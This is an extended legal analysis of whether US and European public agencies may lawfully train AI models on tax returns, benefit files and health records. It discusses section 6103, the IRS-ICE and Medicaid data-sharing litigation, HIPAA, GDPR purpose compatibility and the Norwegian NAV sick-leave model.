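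None of these laws mentions AI training. In comments to Representative Trahan, the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed requiring agencies to get people's written consent before training AI on their information, usually when they collect it. Unless Congress adds such a rule, agencies have to apply existing rules about who may see a record and for what purpose.

### Tax returns

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes tax returns and "return information" confidential. Congress gave the section its present form in 1976, after Watergate and White House efforts to harass people on its "enemies list". Return information includes a taxpayer's name, address, income and debts, and any other data the IRS receives or prepares in connection with a return, such as an auditor's notes or a taxpayer's letter explaining a late payment.

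Federal employees may disclose tax return information only under one of the dozens of exceptions in the Internal Revenue Code, each of which covers particular recipients and purposes. For instance, Barnes and Bernstein mention that the IRS shares return information with HHS to check who qualifies for a state children's health insurance programme. Agencies can write their own routine uses, but only Congress can add an exception to section 6103, and it has not added one for AI development.

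The IRS may still train a task-specific model, because one exception lets Treasury employees, including IRS staff, access returns when their duties require it for "tax administration". The term covers enforcing the tax laws, collecting tax and gathering statistics, so a model that selects returns for audit easily qualifies. Unlike the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception, this one requires the duty itself to serve tax administration.

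A general-purpose model is harder to justify. If only IRS staff used it, mostly for tax work, the agency could argue that building it was part of tax administration, though it would have to explain why the engineers needed real tax returns. The argument fails for a model meant for every department, because drafting letters about passports is not tax administration.

The IRS may also give returns to a contractor to the extent necessary for programming, equipment testing and other services that support tax administration. A company could therefore fine-tune an audit model for the IRS, but it could not use the returns to improve a model it sells to others. Employees of the company or the IRS who wilfully disclose return information without authority commit a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The equivalent offence under the Privacy Act is a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of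 $5,000.

A company could instead ask taxpayers for consent, but a 2019 amendment would then restrict its use of the information to the purpose each taxpayer had expressly agreed to. This strict form of purpose limitation binds the recipient as well as the IRS.

### Tax data without names

Return information does not include data in a form that cannot identify a particular taxpayer, directly or indirectly. This exclusion is meant for statistical studies and similar compilations, so the IRS may publish the average income of dentists in Ohio but not one dentist's return with the name blacked out. In *Church of Scientology of California v. IRS* (1987), the Church sought IRS records with the identifying details removed, and the Supreme Court held that deleting those details does not end the protection. Deleting the names from ten million returns would therefore not, by itself, allow the IRS to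 give the rest to an AI company. Tax law is stricter on this point than the Privacy Act.

A trained model's weights resemble a statistical compilation more closely than a redacted return does, because each weight reflects patterns across millions of returns. If the model cannot reproduce any taxpayer's details, the IRS could argue that the weights are not return information. It could train a model for tax administration and later share it with other departments without an exception. That argument would not cover the training itself, which uses the returns in their original form. It would also look weak if the IRS had planned from the start to build a model for the whole government.

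### The transfer of taxpayers' addresses to ICE

The main recent litigation over section 6103 concerns Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS. In February 2025 ICE asked the IRS to help it find about 700,000 people under final removal orders. The two agencies signed an agreement in April.

They relied on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under which it is investigating and the reason the information is relevant. The information may go only to employees "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it solely for that purpose. Until 2025 the IRS refused requests for an address alone, partly because the requester was supposed to have the address already.

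ICE then sent a file of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS found about 90 per cent of them by matching names and taxpayer numbers, without comparing the address ICE had supplied with its own records. The software checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, like a ZIP code. Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026) quotes the appeals court's remark that any random digits would do, and some of the address fields read "Unknown Address".

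Community groups, unions and others brought three cases. The first challenged only the written agreement, and in February 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to block it (*Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, 2026). The court found that the exception plainly lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request. It did not consider what the agencies had done after signing.

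The second case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, challenged the agencies' actions. A trial judge in Washington stopped the transfers in November 2025, and a different panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld that order on 8 September 2026. The panel held that the procedure was probably unlawful because ICE did not have to supply a taxpayer's address and the IRS did not limit disclosure to people working directly on each investigation. ICE had listed the same employee on all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026). The Caucus had filed a brief supporting the order. The panel warned that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure, as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

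The third case, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026), concerns the addresses ICE already has. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying or using them. The government appealed to the First Circuit, which scheduled argument for 7 October 2026. In its August brief, the Department of Justice argued that the sharing was lawful and that the groups had no standing to sue, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (2026).

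All three rulings are preliminary and concern sharing, and none mentions AI training, but parts of their reasoning would apply to it. In *Centro*, the challengers argued that Congress never intended agencies to use the exception to collect addresses on a mass scale, but the D.C. Circuit refused to add limits that were not in the text. An IRS lawyer could likewise argue that training an audit model counts as "tax administration" if it fits the words, even though nobody in Congress imagined such a model in 1976. A literal reading also works against an agency that has no exception to cite, however useful its model might be.

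An agency that lawfully obtains an address for a criminal investigation may not add it to a training set, because training is not part of that investigation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts also describes a duty to return the information, or make it impossible to disclose, once the agency has finished with it. That duty would be very difficult to fulfil if a model had memorised some of the addresses.

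The September ruling is less of an obstacle to training AI inside the IRS than its tone suggests. The panel objected to automated review of more than a million requests, but the tax administration exception does not require a separate request for each taxpayer. The IRS could therefore train an audit model on millions of returns at once without repeating ICE's mistake.

### Social Security files

Section 1106 of the Social Security Act protects information that the SSA and HHS obtain in running programmes under that Act, such as disability insurance and Medicare. Employees may disclose it only as their agency's regulations or other federal laws allow.

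The section restricts disclosure, so it adds little to the Privacy Act's limits when SSA engineers train a model on the agency's own computers, whether it is a task-specific model that sorts disability claims or a general-purpose one.

The limits on routine uses matter more if a company does the training. The SSA regulations that the *Stafford* judge relied on generally limit routine uses to the agency's own programmes and similar ones that provide income or health benefits. A contractor could train the claims-sorting model under those limits. But to give a company claims for its own general-purpose model, the SSA would probably have to change the regulations as well as publish a routine use. Changing a regulation is usually harder than publishing a routine use, because the agency must respond to significant objections. For research, the regulations favour releasing totals, or individual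 data that nobody can connect to a person.

A disability file also includes the claimant's earnings, which the SSA learns largely from tax forms. Section 6103 still protects that information after it reaches the SSA. An exception lets the SSA have details of wages, self-employment income and tax withheld so that it can administer the Social Security Act. Training the claims-sorting model on these details is plausibly part of administering the Act, but training a model for other departments is not. The exception does not give the SSA complete income tax returns, so engineers who wanted those to predict who might return to work would need a different exception.

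In early 2025 the acting head of the Social Security Administration (SSA) gave ICE tens of thousands of immigrants' addresses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*. The Massachusetts judge refused to issue an order against the SSA because the evidence did not show that it had shared tax information with ICE or was likely to. An address that a claimant writes on a benefit form is not return information merely because the same address appears on a tax return. An agency therefore has to know where each piece of information came from before it trains a model on files that mix tax data with other records.

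### Medicaid and food assistance

Under federal rules, states run Medicaid and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. The Privacy Act does not generally apply to state agencies, but each programme has its own confidentiality rule. Both rules restrict use as well as disclosure, so they apply even if a state trains a model on the records without sharing them.

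A state may use information about Medicaid applicants and recipients only for purposes directly connected with running its Medicaid plan. It could train a model to detect false bills from clinics, and could hire a company to build it. The state could not use the records to train a general-purpose model for the whole state government, or let the company use them to improve its own products.

The SNAP rule, which covers information from households that apply, is somewhat wider. States may disclose the information to people directly connected with running or enforcing SNAP, other federal assistance programmes, or state programmes that receive federal aid, and those people may use it only for that work. The rule would allow training a model that finds households claiming food assistance in two states, and might allow training one that checks eligibility for several benefits. A contractor could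 train either model. The rule would not allow anyone to use the information to train a general-purpose model for schools, police and road engineers.

### The Medicaid rulings

Federal agencies also hold copies of state Medicaid records. In 2025 HHS began sharing some of them with DHS for immigration enforcement, and 20 states sued in California. That August, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of those states' data for this purpose (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE*, 2025). The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* notes that the government had explicitly told people enrolling in Medicaid that it would not use their information this way.

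In December Chhabria allowed part of the sharing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*, the order covers basic information: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Chhabria held that sharing it was "clearly authorized by law" and that the agencies had adequately explained their decision.

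He continued to block the sharing of anything else. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) describes his criticism that the agencies had not explained why a policy limited to basic details would not be enough. The order forbids HHS from sharing even basic details if it cannot separate them from information ICE may not have, such as citizens' records or sensitive health records (Law&Crime quotes the passage). On 3 September 2026, Chhabria clarified that ICE may not obtain the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's).

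The most discouraging part for AI training is that a promise made to people when they enrolled did not prevent a later government from using their details against them. However, a federal statute requires agencies to tell immigration authorities where non-citizens live. AI developers have no comparable statute, so they could not treat the December ruling as general permission to reuse Medicaid records.

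The rest of Chhabria's reasoning would make it harder to collect records for training. HHS would have to say what each kind of data was for and why less would not be enough, which is difficult if it does not yet know how a model will be used. The point about separating records would also be a problem, because a patient's address and diagnosis often appear in the same paragraph of a case note, and nobody can reliably separate them once both have influenced a model's weights.

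### The food assistance rulings

The SNAP dispute began in May 2025, when the Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered every state to hand over personal data on applicants and recipients going back to January 2020. The data included names, birth dates, addresses, Social Security numbers and the value of each person's benefits. USDA cited President Trump's order on information silos. It later threatened to withhold funds from states that refused, including up to $338 million a quarter from California.

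Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, temporarily stopped USDA from withholding the money from nearly all of them. USDA tried again in November with proposed security rules, and this time also asked for immigration status, income and assets.

On 26 February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California partly granted the states' request for protection against the new demand in *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2026). Judge Chesney accepted that USDA may obtain records to check how states run the programme, but only under security rules that both sides accept. She found that the states had good reason to reject the proposed rules, because USDA could have used them to act as a "conduit", passing data to people the SNAP Act does not allow to have it. USDA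 said it had no such plans, but its own system of records notice described uses "well beyond" those the Act permits.

This ruling comes closest to applying purpose limitation to everything that happens to data after a transfer. Although the first recipient was entitled to the data, Chesney also considered where the data could go next. If USDA wanted SNAP records to train a model that finds improper payments, a state could insist on rules restricting the records, and probably any model that might reproduce them, to that purpose. A plan to make the same records available for general AI development would give the state a good reason to refuse.

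The states lost their argument that USDA needed a computer matching agreement because it planned to compare their records with other federal data. Chesney found no earlier case on the point but thought USDA had the stronger argument, because at the time of the transfer it was building a database, not comparing two existing ones. The agencies would have to follow the matching rules if they made such comparisons later. An agency that collects records for training could use this reasoning to postpone the matching rules until it begins to link the files.

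USDA and the Department of Justice have since sued Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania for their data in other courts. In August, Mealey's *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026) reported that the judge in California declined to stop those four suits because such cases must take place where each state agency is located.

### Health records under HIPAA

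The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to a federal privacy rule for health records. The rule covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that process records for them. Among public bodies, it covers Medicare, Medicaid and the hospitals of the Department of Veterans Affairs. It does not cover the IRS, or the SSA when it decides disability claims, so when a doctor sends a claimant's scans to the SSA, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy but not the agency's. A county government that runs a clinic and also collects property taxes can choose to apply the rule only to its health work.

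HIPAA allows the organizations it covers to use identifiable records without the patient's permission for "health care operations", which include improving the quality of care, auditing and detecting fraud. Medicare could therefore train a model to flag suspicious bills, and a veterans' hospital could train one to predict which patients will need to return. Each would have to limit the data to the minimum necessary for the task.

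A general-purpose model fits this category poorly, because the operations must relate to the body's work as an insurer or care provider, and most uses of such a model do not. A hospital might make a reasonable case for a model that only its staff use, to summarise notes and write to patients. It would have more trouble justifying training the same model on psychiatric records to draft job advertisements.

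Research is the other possible route. HIPAA defines it as systematic investigation designed to contribute to knowledge that others can use. An ethics or privacy board can let researchers use identifiable records without patients' permission if the risk to privacy is minimal, the work would be impracticable otherwise, and the researchers have a plan to destroy the identifiers as early as possible. A university team studying whether a model can detect cancer sooner could meet these conditions. A company that only wants a better chatbot is developing a product, and a board should be reluctant to call that research.

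A company can train a model on a hospital's behalf, under a contract that generally permits only what the hospital could do. The company may not use identifiable records to improve its own product. A hospital can also share a "limited data set" for research, public health or operations, which leaves out names and street addresses but may keep towns and dates of treatment. The recipient must agree to restrictions on how it uses the data and may not try to identify anyone.

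HIPAA's privacy rule no longer applies to records once a hospital has de-identified them, so the hospital can give them to an AI company to train any model, including a general-purpose one. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. A qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most parts of a date other than the year, and most geographic detail below state level. A hospital that uses the second method must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

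Removing identifiers would not lift the confidentiality restrictions on a tax return as it can on a health record. It also works less well on free text, such as doctors' notes and the written parts of disability claims, than on billing tables. An AI company that received doctors' notes could combine them with news reports to identify patients, and HIPAA would not normally apply to the company if it did.

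To counter this risk, EPIC recommends techniques such as differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used to protect the results of the 2020 census. Engineers who use it in training add controlled random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. In its basic form, differential privacy ensures that including the warehouse worker's records in training changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The engineers choose ε, and smaller values protect people better. With ε at 0.1, including the worker's records could raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent.

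The noise that differential privacy adds usually makes the model less accurate, particularly for rare conditions, where data is scarce. HIPAA does not require differential privacy, so a hospital can lawfully release its notes for training once it has removed the 18 identifiers.

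## The European compatibility test

Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets one general test for reusing tax returns, benefit claims and hospital records, whereas American law has separate confidentiality rules for each. A public body normally has to apply the test before putting old records to a new use, whether it trains a model itself or gives the records to a developer.

### When the test applies

According to the GDPR text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the test can be replaced by consent from the person the data describe or by an EU or national law. The law must be a "necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" that protects one of the public aims in Article 23, such as public security or an important economic or financial interest of the state. With either, the controller may use the data for the new purpose even if it is incompatible with the old one, although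 the GDPR's other rules still apply.

Consent has to cover specific purposes, and people can withdraw it at any time. A developer would struggle to describe specific purposes for a general-purpose model, and could not easily remove one person's letter from the weights of any trained model.

The test is also unnecessary if the purpose has not changed. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), confirmed this in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually called *Digi*. The court said that compatibility matters only when the new purpose is not identical to the original one. That wording supports Funta and Kohlenz's identity test.

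In all other cases, Article 6(4) requires the controller to take five factors into account:

1. any link between the original purposes and the new ones;
2. the context in which the controller collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, particularly whether they include health data, other special categories or criminal records;
4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
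5. appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means that nobody can attribute the data to a person without extra information that the controller keeps separately.

The list is not exhaustive, and the article does not assign weights to the factors. The controller weighs them itself and must be able to show an authority how it reached its answer.

### How the authorities read the factors

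The fullest guidance on the compatibility test is still the 2013 opinion of the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party. It interprets the 1995 directive, which listed no factors for assessing compatibility. The Working Party urged legislators to add a list, and the GDPR's list closely follows its proposal.

The Working Party judges the link by comparing the purposes themselves, not the controller's wording of them. A test based on wording would encourage controllers to write ever more legalistic statements of purpose. A new use is close to the old one if the original purpose implied it or if it is a logical next step. Two of the opinion's examples use the same household electricity readings. In one, a tax authority wants them to find occupied homes that people have declared empty, which the Working Party considers incompatible. In the other, the network operator wants them to catch customers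 who tamper with their meters. This is probably compatible, because preventing fraud follows from supplying energy and charging for it. In both examples the readings are revealing and the penalties are serious. The operator had added safeguards, but the closer link seems to be the main reason the outcomes differ.

Context depends on what a reasonable person in the same situation would expect their data to be used for. The Working Party also looks at the balance of power, and applies the test more strictly if people had little choice about providing their data, for example because the law obliged them to. Most tax and benefits records fall into this category. The range of compatible uses is even narrower if confidentiality was promised, or is implied by a profession such as medicine.

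The more sensitive the data, the narrower that range is. It may also matter that the people are vulnerable, as many benefit claimants are.

Consequences can be good or bad, and they include the distress of losing control over one's information. An uncertain effect counts against the controller, as does the existence of a less harmful way to reach the same goal. In one example, a local authority's housing department wants to search a database of people claiming housing grants for addresses with several claimants, because landlords may have divided those houses into flats without fire precautions. The search might make tenants safer, but they might also face penalties. The Working Party calls this a borderline case and suggests telling tenants about the fire rules when they apply for grants and giving them time to comply.

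Safeguards can compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in the test. The Working Party attaches particular importance to "functional separation", which means ensuring that nobody uses the data to make decisions about the individuals they describe. In its discussion of big data, it says that an organisation looking for general trends may pass the test with good functional separation, but one that wants to predict how particular customers will behave almost always needs opt-in consent.

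This distinction gives developers one of their better arguments, since training a model looks much more like finding trends than profiling a customer. But the separation fails if officials can later query the model about a named taxpayer and get an answer drawn from that person's letters.

### The *Digi* judgment

Digi is a Hungarian internet and television provider. In April 2018, after a server failure, it copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database and forgot to delete the database afterwards. In September 2019, an ethical hacker told the company that he had accessed the data of around 322,000 people. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forint, about €248,000, and Digi challenged the decision in court.

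The CJEU treated the copying itself as further processing. It left the final decision on compatibility to the Hungarian court but explained how to make it. It held that the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purposes and the new processing, which must also respect customers' legitimate expectations. The judges saw such a link here, because errors in the database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for. The file contained no indication that the data were sensitive, that the testing had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing.

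The court also ruled that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the tests and corrections required, and that its oversight did not excuse keeping it longer. A tax office that copies letters into a training store would face the same limit. It would also have to justify keeping the letters for the next version of the model.

*GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the law firm Bird & Bird's account of what followed in Hungary, describes a looser approach in which meeting even one of the conditions may be enough. That would let a controller pass the test just by encrypting its files. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the Working Party's view that controllers should normally weigh the relevant factors together, or with *Digi* itself, where the judges considered all five.

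### Whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis

Any processing under the GDPR needs a legal basis, such as consent or a task in the public interest. Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible new use needs its own legal basis.

The disagreement comes from recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction. It states that a compatible use requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". Read literally, this lets a tax office that lawfully collected letters under its public task rely on the same basis for any compatible use of them.

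Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a commentary by a German data protection lawyer, calls the sentence "misleadingly worded" and says that the further processing must have a legal basis. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party had already taken this position under the old directive, holding that a controller needs both compatibility and a legal basis. It feared that controllers would otherwise justify an incompatible use simply by finding a new legal basis for it. The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR would have allowed this for every basis except legitimate interests. The final text allows it only for consent and for laws that meet the conditions described above.

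In *Digi*, the CJEU repeated that all processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6, but a supporter of the literal reading can answer that the original basis meets this requirement. A later ruling gives Helbing's side more support. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a Swedish civil case in which a company's opponent wanted to use as evidence a staff register that the company had compiled for tax control. The CJEU assessed this change of purpose under Article 6(3), which deals with the legal basis for public tasks, as well as under Article 6(4).

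The stricter reading seems better, since recitals help to interpret a law's articles but cannot override them. Under the literal reading, a tax office needs only to show that training is compatible with handling tax. The stricter reading also requires it to show that training on these letters is necessary for a public task, which is difficult if it could buy a model that works just as well.

### Telling people before the new use begins

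A controller that passes the test must still tell people about the new purpose and their rights, including the right to object, before the new use begins. A tax office, for example, must do so before engineers copy the letters, because the copying is already part of the new use.

Timing matters more for training than for most other uses. Someone who objects before training can ask the office to leave their letters out, but removing them afterwards would mean training the model again. Under the regulation published on EUR-Lex, a person can object to processing based on a public task on grounds relating to their own situation. The controller must then show that its interest is compelling enough to override theirs.

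Recital 62 mentions exceptions, including cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort, given their number and the age of the data. The GDPR's articles limit that exception to data the controller obtained from a source other than the people themselves. A tax office received the letters directly from taxpayers, so it would have to inform them unless a national law exempts it. It could perhaps do so with a notice in the next annual tax form, though people who have since moved abroad would be harder to reach.

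### Health data and Article 9

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data and other special categories, such as data on religion or trade union membership, unless a specific exception applies. Compatibility with the original purpose is not one of the exceptions. A hospital could therefore have a very strong case under Article 6(4) and still be unable to train a model on its patients' records.

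One exception is explicit consent. Others depend on EU or national laws with suitable safeguards, in fields such as social protection, public health and the management of health services. The recitals give the example of improving the quality and cost-effectiveness of procedures for settling health insurance claims. With such a law, a public health insurer could plausibly train a model that sorts claims. A general-purpose model would be much harder to fit into any of these fields. The recitals also warn that processing health data for public health reasons should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for other purposes. This could well happen if a model reaches the open market.

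The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party in 2018 as the joint body of the national authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which is about AI models, cites a 2023 CJEU ruling involving Meta. Under that ruling, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

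This could affect tax offices as well as hospitals. People tell the tax office that they paid late because they were in hospital, or ask whether they can deduct the cost of a wheelchair. A tax office could argue that letters which arrived separately over ten years are not a single set, and that it can filter out the sensitive ones. But filtering software would miss some, such as a letter in which someone mentions weekly trips to a dialysis clinic without naming an illness.

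### What the EDPB left open

Neither *Digi* nor the 2013 opinion is about training AI. Opinion 28/2024 concerns AI models, but its paragraph 17 excludes compatibility of purposes and Article 9 from the analysis. The EDPB says there only that Article 6(4) may be relevant to developing and deploying AI models and that authorities should assess whether it applies. It also reminds authorities that they are responsible for investigating particular models case by case.

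Two national authorities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same project. The Working Party complained in 2013 that countries were applying purpose limitation differently, and that problem remains for AI training.

### A tax office that pre-trains on taxpayers' letters

Suppose a national tax office has kept ten years of letters from taxpayers. It wants to use them, names included, to pre-train a general-purpose language model on its own computers. Its staff will use the model to write, translate, summarise and program. The taxpayers have not consented, no law specifically permits the training, and the office does not claim to be doing research.

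The link between the purposes is weak. People wrote to the office to query a bill, explain a delay or appeal against a decision, and the office kept the letters to deal with those matters. Using the model to answer similar letters has a real connection to that purpose, but staff may also use it to write software or job advertisements. The office could say that all these tasks help it collect tax, but by that standard almost everything a tax office does would be linked, and the CJEU's terms "specific" and "sufficiently close" would mean very little.

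The context counts heavily against the office. Taxpayers have little choice about writing, since they have to explain why they are appealing. They would expect a caseworker to read the letter, and perhaps a supervisor or a judge, but not an engineer assembling a training set. Many countries also have tax secrecy laws. Under Recital 50, further processing should not go ahead if it conflicts with a binding duty of secrecy, so such a law could stop the project regardless of the other factors.

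The nature of the data also counts against compatibility. Letters reveal debts, divorces and family quarrels as well as income, and some contain health data, which Article 9 covers.

The likely consequences are more mixed. Training involves no decision about any taxpayer, and the office's replies might become faster and clearer. However, the EDPB accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that someone may be able to extract them. A clerk who asks for a sample letter about inheritance could receive details of a real family's dispute. The Working Party would also count it against the office that a model can learn to write from published text instead.

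The office keeps the letters and the model on its own machines and can restrict who uses them. These safeguards protect the letters from outsiders but do little to prevent leaks between departments.

The project probably fails the compatibility test. Its consequences are arguable and its safeguards could improve, but the link between the purposes, the context of collection and the nature of the data all weigh against compatibility.

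**Fine-tuning for tax replies only.** The office now fine-tunes an existing model on the same letters, together with the replies its staff sent. The model only drafts answers to taxpayers, and a caseworker checks each one. The link between the original and new purposes changes most, because the office has the letters in order to answer them, and better answers are a plausible next step, much as catching meter fraud was for the electricity company. The context also favours compatibility a little more, because a taxpayer would be less surprised by this use.

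The nature of the data stays the same, but the consequences may get slightly worse because a fine-tuned model may retain more of each letter. The office would have a good chance of passing the test if it removed the most private letters and checked whether the model repeats the rest. It would still need an exception under Article 9 for any remaining health data.

**Pseudonymised text.** Suppose instead that the office goes back to its general-purpose model but replaces names, addresses and tax numbers with codes and stores the key securely. This strengthens the safeguards and makes harmful consequences less likely. But the text is still personal data, and it may not even meet the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation, because a letter from "the only vet on the island" identifies its writer without the key.

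Using codes also does not strengthen the link between the original purpose and the new one. The Working Party allows safeguards to compensate for a change of purpose only if the assessment as a whole favours the change, and here the two purposes are still far apart. The codes would bring the project closer to passing, but I would not expect most authorities to accept it.

**Release to the public.** Finally, the office keeps the names in the letters, trains the general-purpose model as first planned, and publishes the weights. The consequences change most, because the Working Party treats public disclosure, access by large numbers of people and use by other controllers in unknown settings as signs of a more serious impact. A leak could now reach a neighbour, a journalist or a lender, not just a clerk bound by tax secrecy. The safeguards also weaken, because the office can no longer control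 who uses the model.

The tax office could regain some control by hosting the model instead of releasing its weights, and by blocking answers that contain personal details. This would make leaks less likely, but it would not strengthen the link between a public chatbot and the reason people wrote to the office.

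## Why European public bodies need a law that permits training

A company that wants to train a model on its customers' letters can claim a legitimate interest in doing so and weigh it against its customers' interests. A tax office cannot, because Article 6(1) of the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. Recital 47 explains that it is for the legislature to decide by law when authorities may process personal data. The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, would therefore do little for a tax office, since the proposal's article on AI relies on legitimate interests.

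Most of the other legal bases are no better. Taxpayers have no contract with the tax office, and the validity of their consent is doubtful when they depend on its decisions. That usually leaves the performance of a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in law.

### What the law has to contain

Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, EU or national law must lay down the basis for processing personal data for a public task. That law must either state the purpose of the processing or give the authority a task for which the processing is necessary. It must also serve a public interest and be proportionate. *Zur Verwendung personenbezogener Steuerdaten zu Forschungszwecken* (2021), a paper by the German parliament's research service, describes the result as a ban with exceptions, under which a tax office may not process personal data unless it can cite a permission.

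A well-drafted law on training could supply the legal basis for training and remove the need to show that training is compatible with collecting tax, because a law that is necessary for one of the public aims in Article 23 can replace the compatibility test. A law that only sets up a tax office and requires it to collect tax does not replace that test, and it supplies a legal basis only for the processing needed to collect tax.

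Agencies and their critics disagree about how detailed the law must be, and each side can cite a recital of the GDPR. Recital 45 says that not every processing operation needs its own law. An agency can infer that a law requiring it to pay sickness benefit also covers the tools it needs to do so. Recital 41 says that a legal basis should be clear and precise, and that people should be able to foresee how it will apply to them. A critic can answer that nobody who reads a law on sickness benefit would foresee engineers using their medical certificate to train software.

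The CJEU's 2017 judgment in *Puškár* gives the agencies some help. A Slovak tax authority kept a confidential list of people it suspected of fronting for companies, and one of them objected. According to EU Law Radar, the court held that such a list is lawful only if it is necessary for the authority's tasks and grounded in law. A law that assigns the authority the task of fighting tax fraud can meet the second condition even if it doesn't mention lists. But the authority used the list to deal with the people on it, whereas training uses one group's records to build a tool for dealing with another group. This makes it harder to argue that using any particular record is necessary.

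### An agreement between agencies is not enough

The CJEU had already ruled on a case in which the law left the details to the agencies. Romania's tax administration passed the declared incomes of Smaranda Bara and other self-employed people to the National Health Insurance Fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions from them. They complained that nobody had told them about the transfer. In *Bara*, the CJEU (2015) held that public bodies may not transfer and process personal data in this way without informing the people concerned in advance.

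The court applied the 1995 directive, not the GDPR. Kotula (2015) points out in a commentary that the judgment dealt with two operations, each with its own duty to inform. The tax administration had to tell people about the transfer, and the insurer had to tell them about its own use of the data it received.

Romanian law let public bodies send data to the insurer, but according to Agence Europe's *prior notification needed if public administrative bodies share personal data*, it did not define which data they could send or how. The two agencies had agreed those details in a protocol. Under the directive, only legislation could create exceptions to the duty to inform, so the protocol could not create one.

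*Bara* is mainly about notice, and the people who sued had received demands for money, which training a model on their data would not by itself cause. Its reasoning about the protocol still matters for training, because leaving the details to that agreement was part of what went wrong in Romania. If a tax office and a health insurer wanted to pool their records to train a fraud model, a memorandum signed by their directors would not replace the law that Article 6(3) requires. American computer matching law, by contrast, relies heavily on such documents.

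### NAV's model for predicting sick leave

The clearest European example of an agency with permission to use a model but perhaps not to build one comes from Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. NAV, the country's labour and welfare administration, follows up people on sick leave, partly by holding meetings with them and their employers. It suspected that many of these meetings wasted the time of employers, doctors, its own advisers and the people on leave. It wanted to use machine learning to predict who would still need follow-up two months later, so that advisers could judge more accurately when a meeting was worthwhile.

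The case looked easy because the model had one task, NAV already held the records, and advisers would make the decisions. NAV took the project to the Norwegian data protection authority's regulatory sandbox, where the authority and an organisation work together on the legal problems of a planned system.

The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's report *NAV* concludes that the agency of that name had a legal basis for using AI to help decide whether a person needed follow-up or a meeting. But it was uncertain whether that basis allowed the agency to use personal data to develop the algorithm.

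The two answers differ because using the model and developing it involve different people's records. When an adviser runs the model on the file of a teacher who has been off work for three months with back pain, NAV is processing the teacher's data to make a decision about the teacher. Without the model, the adviser would open the same file for the same reason. To develop the model, engineers need the files of many people whose sick leave is over. NAV has nothing left to decide about most of them and uses their records only to improve how it handles other people's cases. A law that lets NAV process data to follow people up therefore fits using the model well but fits developing it badly.

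NAV could argue that permission to use a model must include permission to develop it, because a model has to be built before it can be used. This argument has some force for sick leave, because a model that predicts Norwegian absences has to learn from records of them, which NAV has. NAV was already following people up without the model, though, so the model is useful for the task but not obviously necessary. The argument would be much weaker for a general-purpose model, since an agency can buy one from a company that built it without sick-leave records.

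The Norwegian Data Protection Authority saw this as a wider problem than NAV's, observing that the laws allowing public bodies to process personal data are rarely worded in a way that permits machine learning. It said NAV would need a "clear and explicit supplementary legal basis" in legislation to develop the model further. The authority saw a benefit in such legislation beyond legal certainty, because the consultations and reports that precede a new law would give public-sector AI a democratic foundation.

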